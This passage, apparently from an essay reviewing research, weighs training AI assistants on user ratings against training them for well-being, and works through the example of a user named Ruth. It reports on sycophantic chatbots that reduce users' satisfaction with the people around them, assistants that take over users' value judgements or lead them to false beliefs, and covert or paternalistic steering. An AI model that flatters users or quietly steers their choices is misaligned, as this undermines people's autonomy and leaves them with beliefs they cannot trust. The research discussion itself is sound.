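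People who used the sycophantic chatbot consistently felt more understood by it and found it more helpful. But over the three weeks they reported less satisfaction with their interactions with other people than the neutral group did (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues found that lower satisfaction was associated with a smaller gap between how understood people felt by the chatbot and by the people in their lives. The chatbots didn't differ in their effect on mood and emotions. The effect on satisfaction is small, but it could matter if hundreds of millions of people talk to such systems for years.

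In a separate experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each kind of chatbot without being told which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easy to talk to, but were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful. Yet when the researchers asked another group of participants what they wanted from a conversation about a personal problem, those people valued understanding and reassurance far more from someone close to them than from an AI system.

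The people who chose the sycophantic chatbot were not the ones who used it for three weeks, so these results together don't show that people choose a chatbot that makes them less satisfied with their friends. The researchers also report no measure of whether anyone regretted using the chatbot.

Sharma and colleagues do report some regret. The team, two of whom then worked at Anthropic, used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, for ones that could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that weren't really their own, or to actions that didn't fit their values. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of these effects got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

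Some users had Claude write messages to partners or relatives, sent them, and came back upset. Some of them wrote "It wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition." Conversations in which users had acted on Claude's words in this way got fewer thumbs up than average. Conversations in which users had come to believe something false got more thumbs up than average, probably because most of those users never noticed. Users can therefore express regret with a thumbs-down only if they discover the mistake before the conversation ends.

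These studies lack what would be the most useful evidence, which is how people judge an assistant's answers months later. Khambatta and colleagues and Milli and colleagues asked people for their reactions on the spot, and Sharma and colleagues could see regret only when a user expressed it in the same conversation. People clearly give high ratings to some things that they don't endorse when asked in another way, but it is much less clear how often they look back months later and wish an assistant had answered differently.

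Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, would correct the problem. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over a user's judgement, had Claude produce up to 32 responses to each, and selected the response the preference model scored highest. The selected responses took over the user's judgement about as often as responses chosen at random. The model was therefore less biased towards such responses than users' raw ratings were, but it did little to discourage them.

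### What should replace preferences?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the trouble goes deeper than poor signals. They argue that even a perfect record of a person's preferences would be the wrong target, for several reasons:

- People construct their preferences from reasons and values, so the preferences are not the most basic thing to follow.
- A single score for each option hides the fact that people may have no common measure for values such as friendship and achievement.
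- Preferences change over time and differ between contexts, and then it is unclear what matching them would mean.
- The standard theory of rational choice doesn't say which preferences are acceptable.

Ruth's case illustrates the third reason. An assistant that matches her preferences has to decline the post at nine in the evening and accept it at nine in the morning. Her real preference is arguably her total ranking of the options, in Hausman's sense, but a developer who collects clicks and ratings isn't measuring that ranking.

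Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, and that everyone affected should have a say in those standards. We already judge doctors and lawyers by the standards of their roles, which require more than pleasing the client. The proposal's weakness is that an assistant has no single established role. For example, a good secretary would write Ruth's email, while a good friend would ask what had happened since the morning.

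Anderson and colleagues would let her decide. They want companies to offer at least one opt-in mode that aims at long-term well-being. A user could choose a "concierge" that carries out requests, a "collaborator" that thinks them through with the user, or a "coach" that challenges them. To train the coach, developers could compare whole conversations and favour those that ended in less regret or more clarity. This would take a lot of work, because someone has to find out how things turned out. An easier method is to score single replies for qualities that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping a person to live with uncertainty. Researchers would first have to check that those qualities predict better outcomes.

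Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue in *Positive Alignment* that AI systems should actively help people flourish as well as avoid harm. They define flourishing as a mixture of health, satisfaction, purpose, character and close relationships, and accept that the mixture differs between people and cultures. They want people and communities to decide for themselves what a system should pursue, so their view is less like an objective list than it first appears. It also leaves open what a system should do for someone who decides to pursue only comfort.

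Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, try to make flourishing measurable. They divide it into physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, and want safeguards so that a gain in one can't make up for serious damage to another. If Ruth's finances improved while she lost all her friends, her average might rise, but the measure would still count the loss as a failure. They say the measure is not ready to be an AI system's reward. Nobody has tested it in a field trial or worked out how to weight each part, and a system that pursued a flawed score would exploit its flaws.

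*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) starts from the fact that AI systems influence what people want, and warns that a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create. If months of conversation with a flattering assistant make Ruth want constant reassurance, she may rate the assistant more and more highly without being any better off.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) concludes that developers should govern how a system changes people's preferences over time, instead of treating them as fixed targets. The paper distinguishes several layers of preference, from passing wants, through practical goals and a sense of identity, to lasting values. A system may influence every layer, but the changes should be coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection. The system should also leave people more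 able to act for themselves.

This seems right about the danger. A rule against all influence would be useless, because an assistant influences Ruth whether it asks about her mornings or silently writes the email. But the limits are hard to apply. Different ways of reflecting can lead to different verdicts, and an assistant that talks to someone every day is part of how they reflect. If it gradually persuades Ruth to go and she later approves, her approval is weak evidence that its influence was acceptable.

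### The objection from paternalism

Suppose the assistant asks Ruth whether she has changed her mind. She may be grateful, or she may reply that she asked for an email, not advice. It is her life, and a company she has never dealt with in person has decided how hard it should be for her to turn down a job. People have long objected to officials and experts who overrule others for their own good, and an AI system could do this to millions of people at once in ways they don't notice. Laukkonen and colleagues worry about systems that steer users towards hidden values and present this as kindness. Sharma and colleagues want assistants to protect people's autonomy, and think an assistant that replaces a user's values with its own can disempower them, however good its intentions.

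Defenders of well-being as a target can point out that current assistants steer people too. If an assistant has learned from ratings to approve of whatever its users propose, it will tell Ruth that declining is wise if she plans to decline, and that accepting is wise if she plans to accept the next morning. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that training on ratings is neutral, but it doesn't answer someone who wants the assistant to write the email without expressing an opinion.

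An assistant can avoid imposing a standard by asking the user for one. Ruth could choose the coach when she sets up the assistant, and its question would then be one she had asked for. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance a person consents to from goals that experts impose. Khambatta and colleagues suggest that systems could learn each person's ideals, so that no official has to decide what is best for everybody.

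Asking people works less well when they are divided about what they are choosing. If Ruth chooses the coach on Sunday morning and switches to the concierge on Monday evening, both choices are hers, and the assistant needs a reason to treat one as the real one. People may also choose the mode that pleases them. Ibrahim and colleagues infer from their experiment that offering a choice of styles probably won't be enough to protect users. Their evidence is limited because the participants saw no labels, and some might have avoided a chatbot openly described as always agreeing with them.

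Anderson and colleagues add that users should always be able to override the assistant. If Ruth tells it to write the email anyway, it will. This removes the worst kind of paternalism, because nobody forces her to do anything. But she is most likely to override it when her wish to stay is strongest, and if she trusts her morning judgement, that is when she would want help. The assistant could make her wait until the next day, but that would take away some of the freedom the override was meant to protect. An override also doesn't help people who don't know that the assistant is steering them. Anderson and colleagues admit that defaults, labels and the way a choice is presented can still influence users, and they want companies to have these checked.

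The assistant can also give reasons, ideally ones based on the user's own goals. If it says, "You said this morning that the wells mattered more to you than being near home," it treats Ruth as someone who can think, and she can answer that she was wrong or that her sister is ill. A reason is also easier to check than a silent change in what the assistant shows her. This is probably the best of the replies, but it depends on her checking. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined for distorted value judgements, users nearly always asked for the assistant's moral verdict and rarely disputed it. A fluent assistant can find good reasons for either way of life, so whichever it mentions first may have more influence than it deserves. It can also repeat only the reasons Ruth has put into words. If her reluctance to go is a sign of something she hasn't yet noticed, reminding her of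 her arguments may make it harder to see.

For Ruth, it seems best to combine these replies. The assistant should write the email, mention in one sentence that she reached the opposite conclusion that morning, and offer to keep the draft until tomorrow. If she tells it to send the email, it should do so without arguing. The reminder takes a few seconds at most and repeats her own judgement. But the assistant can give it only because she also talked to it in the mornings. If someone talked to it only late at night, when she was tired and wanted to stay, it would have no considered judgement to remind her of. It would have to do as she asked, or ask for her reasons when she was least inclined to give them.
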